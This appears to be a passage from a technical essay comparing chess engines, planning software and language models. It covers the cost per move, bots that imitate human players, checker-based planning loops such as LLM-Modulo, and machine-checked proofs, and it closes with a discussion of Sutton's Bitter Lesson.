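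Familiarity with a game matters much more when a model is not given the written rules. Aguilar Martín gave models only records of random games and asked them to write the rules. The models succeeded in two of five attempts at an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, probably because they already knew similar games. They failed all five attempts each at the 5×5 chess-like game and at Trike, a little-known board game. When given the rules, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in four of five attempts at each of these two games. The even smaller GPT-5 nano succeeded in all five attempts at Trike but in none at the chess-like game, whose moves are harder to represent in code.

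These experiments show that models can write correct rules for games they have not seen before. They provide much less evidence about whether an agent could build a strong engine for such a game. Lehrach and colleagues used a general search method and compared it mainly with a language model not trained for those games. The agents that built chess engines, by contrast, could draw on decades of published work on search and evaluation.

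## Which tasks suit engines and which suit language models

A language model can now play a game itself, call a program that plays it, or write that program. Which option makes sense depends on a few properties of the task, and chess shows why each property matters.

A program can enforce rules only if somebody can write them all down, as is possible for chess. Looking ahead also requires an exact simulator, code that works out what each action leads to. An engine can calculate the position after any move, but nobody can calculate how a customer will react to a letter, so a search through possible letters would rest on guesses. It also helps if a program can score the result. AlphaZero could learn chess from self-play because the rules determine who has won.

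The choice also depends on how much error a task can tolerate. An engine can often choose the second-best move and still beat any human, but an illegal move can make it lose the game. The more decisions a program makes, the lower its error rate must be. A move generator that counts 1.4 billion moves per second would make 1,400 errors every second if it got one move in a million wrong.

These properties often differ between parts of the same task.

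| Task | Can code state the rules? | Can a program score the result? | What suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a move is legal | yes | yes | a move generator |
| Choosing a strong move | yes | yes, by the results of games | an engine |
| Playing like a person rated 1400 | yes | yes, against records of human games | a network trained on those games |
| Reading a handwritten scoresheet | for the moves, not the handwriting | partly | an image-reading model and a move generator |
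| Explaining a plan to a beginner | no | only the facts about the board | a language model with an engine |
| Learning a game without instructions | not at first | yes, the game reports success | a general model |

### The cost of one move

Tang tested Stockfish 18 on puzzles with a forced checkmate in at most three moves. The engine had a twentieth of a second per position and found a correct move every time. On a computer rented for a dollar an hour, each move would cost about 0.0014 cents.

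A blog post, *LLMs and path autonomy*, gives comparable figures for two reasoning models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their first game lasted 39 moves and cost $8 for GPT-5.5 and $5 for Opus, or about 21 and 13 cents per move. A GPT-5.5 move therefore costs about 15,000 times as much as the engine's. The longest answers ran to about 25,000 tokens, which would take more than four minutes at 100 tokens per second. In the second game, GPT-5.5 used up its $15 budget and lost after the harness began playing random moves in its place.

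Other models are much cheaper, as the prices on chessbenchllm show.

| Model and reasoning effort | Rating | Average cost per game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | $3.95 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, medium | 2025 | $0.10 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 501 | at least $4.20 |

Paying more does not reliably buy better play. Prices are also falling quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon came out nine months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and plays at about the same level for an eleventh of the cost. If a game takes 40 moves, Carbon's moves cost just under a cent each, which is still about 600 times the engine's price.

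A language model is affordable for a few decisions that need wide knowledge, but not as the evaluation function inside a large search. At Carbon's price per move, using one costs about 35 cents for one game, but judging 50,000 positions would cost about $440. An engine that examines a million positions per second gets through that many in a twentieth of a second, and it does this for every move it plays.

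### Playing like a person

Someone who wants to practise against a player rated 1400 gets little from Stockfish, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a person. In a test described by Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Stockfish limited to a player's rating chose the player's actual move in only 24–40% of positions. (This Marcus develops a chess training program and is not the critic Gary Marcus.)

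The rules are just as exact when the task is to predict human moves, but success means matching what people play, which can be measured against records of human games. The first Maia models learned from such records, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that they predicted human moves better than Stockfish or Leela at every skill level they covered. Adding tree search made their predictions worse, probably because search finds moves that people overlook.

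Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the latest version, Maia-3, which has 79 million parameters. It receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings, and gives each move a probability. To represent a rating k, it mixes two learned lists of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

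For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the mixture is 70% weak and 30% strong. All ratings share the same two lists, so games by players rated 1400 and 1600 also help the model predict someone rated 1500.

Maia-3, a network built to imitate human players, predicted 57.1% of the moves in 884,049 positions from human games, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models. The general language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did better than the original Maia models, at 53.7%, but it is vastly larger than Maia-3. No model could reach 100%, because the same person may choose a different move in the same position on another day.

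Allie, another program of this kind, started as GPT-2. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, replaced its vocabulary with the 1,968 possible moves in UCI notation and a few labels, then trained it on 91 million Lichess games. It can no longer write text, but it predicts how long a person would think about a move and when they would resign. The predicted time t also sets the number of search simulations:

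N = ⌊c · t⌋

The constant c makes the average 50, so a position that people would think about for three times as long as usual gets about 150. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. Search may make a program worse at predicting moves, as it did with Maia, yet still help it match the strength of good players.

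Allie's preferred move was legal in practically every position from human games, but in only 96.6% of positions from random games where the king was in check. A program that imitates people this well still needs a move generator to catch the remaining illegal moves.

Marcus compared newer versions on 28,000 positions from blitz games in September 2026. Allie 2.0, Maia-3 and Marcus's own Chessbook-1 practically tied, predicting between 57.3% and 57.5% of the moves, although Allie 2.0 has about 70 times as many parameters as Maia-3. Accurate prediction does not guarantee the right playing strength. In Marcus's example, a model that puts 5% of its probability on strange blunders would make about two in a 40-move game.

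### Scoresheets, explanations and games without instructions

Tournament players write down their moves by hand. Nobody can state exact rules for which marks count as a d, so reading the handwriting suits a model that has learned from images. But the moves themselves follow exact rules, and a program can use these to reject some readings. Suppose White's next move in the sample position from the first section could be read as Bd3, Bb3 or Bd8. Only Bd3 is legal. Bd3 and Bd2 are both legal, but later moves may settle which was played. If White castles kingside on the next move, the bishop must have gone to d3, because after Bd2 the other bishop would still be on f1, where it blocks castling.

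The software should not assume that every entry is a legal move. Players sometimes write down the wrong move, and a game can contain an illegal move that nobody noticed. When no legal reading fits, the software should show the entry to a person instead of forcing a match.

There is no comparable set of rules for explaining a position to a beginner. An engine can calculate that taking the pawn on d5 with the queen loses eight points of material, but a beginner needs to hear that Black's queen guards the pawn. There is no formula for choosing which of the many true statements about a position will help most. A language model can choose and write the explanation while ordinary code checks its claims about the board. Queen's training did not include this check.

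An engine cannot play a game until someone supplies the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) built *ARC-AGI-3* from games that come without rules, so a player must experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as success. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so here too the harness makes a large difference.

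Aguilar Martín's models, by contrast, mostly failed to work out rules from records of random games. They were smaller, but they also could not choose which games they saw. A player in ARC-AGI-3 can run its own experiments, such as walking into a wall to test whether it blocks movement.

### Proposing and checking plans

Planning software solves a problem like a chess engine's, but without an opponent. A planning task describes a starting state, the possible actions and a goal. For example, a package in Paris has to reach London by truck. Planners read such tasks in a formal language called PDDL. A separate program, VAL, can check that each step of a plan is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

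Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans reliably. They proposed an arrangement called LLM-Modulo:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Programs called critics examine it. Hard critics, such as VAL, test whether it is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and these can be language models.
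3. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, which may list one fault, every fault or none.
4. The model proposes another plan, and the loop continues until every hard critic accepts one or the attempts run out.

Any plan that passes the critics is correct by their rules, but the model may never produce one. In tests with up to 15 rounds, the arrangement solved 82% of block-stacking tasks, but only about 10% of the same tasks when the researchers disguised them by renaming the objects and actions. VAL works equally well with any names, but the model had trouble producing plausible plans with the new ones.

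Feedback from a checker does not always help. Tang applied LLM-Modulo to chess puzzles. ChessGPT found the right move in 33.8% of positions with engine feedback explaining its errors, but in 58.7% with ten attempts and no feedback. Tang suggests that the method helps less when a model has already learned some of the information in the feedback.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner can be far more efficient when one exists for the task. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, with the planner Fast Downward on 600 block-stacking tasks. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them in about 40 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved them all in 0.12 seconds each.

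Since then, language models have caught up on the number of tasks solved. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested the models on 360 new tasks, some of which needed hundreds of steps. The table compares the best model with Scorpion Maidu, the best of three planners.

| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---:|---:|
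| Making and serving snacks (45 tasks) | 44 | 23 |
| Tightening nuts with spanners (45) | 45 | 30 |
| Directing planetary rovers (45) | 16 | 31 |
| Operating lifts (45) | 36 | 45 |
| All eight types (360) | 245 | 234 |

Gemini still solved 231 tasks when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with random letters. The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but the reasons for using a checker remain, and the researchers counted a plan only if the checker VAL accepted it. The planners ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics chips. Their results also differ so much by type of task that running both a planner and a language model and keeping any valid plan would solve more tasks than either alone.

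A program that checks finished plans, such as VAL, cannot show that no plan exists. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 impossible planning tasks. It recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but the model could keep proposing new ones indefinitely. A search through every reachable state can determine whether a plan exists, much as retrograde analysis determines the result of a chess ending.

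A language model can also translate a person's request into a goal that a planner can use. In Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood's *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), six models translated goals that video game testers had written in informal language. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The planner cannot detect a mistranslated goal that is still valid PDDL, so it will find a correct plan for something the tester did not ask for.

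### When a proof checker can settle the matter

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One person reading eight hours a day, at ten seconds per line, would need about 16 years to finish it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

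Lean's checker resembles a chess move generator, since it accepts or rejects each step whether or not the step is useful. A series of valid steps that ends in the theorem is a complete proof, so mathematics suits a proposer and a checker better than chess does. In chess, legal moves can still lose the game, so someone also has to judge whether they are good. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend, for the same reason that Balyo's planner can solve the wrong problem.

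The method can also apply to software. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), language models write planning programs with proofs that they work for every valid task of a given type. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than perft, which missed the promotion bug in Colossus.

Law and medicine allow only partial checks. Software can confirm that a court case cited in a legal brief exists, or that a dose is below a stated limit, but it cannot determine whether two cases are alike in the ways that matter, a question on which judges disagree. In medicine, even the outcome may not show whether a decision was right, because a doctor sees how a patient did on one treatment but not how the same patient would have done on another. Trials can show which treatment works better on average, but not whether it was the right choice for one patient.

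Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar limit in planning space missions, where each human or automated critic can at best find no objection to a plan. Such checks still remove errors, but someone has to take responsibility for judging what they cannot settle.

### Sutton's argument and the code that survived

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. One of his examples was chess, where programs designed around human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on deep search.

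Later events mostly support him. Stockfish's developers replaced decades of hand-written evaluation with a neural network, and a general language model now outperforms prize-winning planners on planning tasks. But every top engine still relies on exact code for the rules.

Monroe and colleagues' results also complicate the argument. Their network treats each square as a token, and a transformer has to compute how much each token should draw on every other. They add a number b for each pair of squares, which depends on the position:

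weight of square j for square i = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij)

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the network computes for each square. For a rook on c1, b is large for squares a rook could reach from there. In its 2024 network, DeepMind instead numbered the squares in a line, so opposite corners are far apart even though a bishop can cross between them in one move.

In a test with small networks, the new method gained 83 Elo points over a simple one that learns a fixed code for each square, and it matched that method's strength with about 60% of the computation. The full engine Leela gained more than 100 points from the new design, but it was compared with an older type of network, so the treatment of the board may not account for the whole gain. Fitting the network to the shape of the problem clearly helped. But the network learned the values of b from games, without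 being given the rules for how a rook moves, so Sutton could fairly count this as a success for learning.

A defender of Sutton can also say that he meant knowledge of how to play well, while the rules only define the game. Engines still use rule code, but this doesn't prove that people must keep writing it, because coding agents can now write the move generator.

One argument against learning the rules is that it offers little when exact code already applies them. Correct code makes no errors, so a network can at best match it, and needs far more computation to do so. Search benefits from faster computers partly because a move generator can supply millions of legal positions per second. If a language model had to supply them, the same computing power would support a much smaller search. The argument seems stronger for chess, whose rules are short and rarely change, than for a tax code or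 a company's procedures, where writing down every rule and keeping the program up to date may cost more than the occasional mistake.
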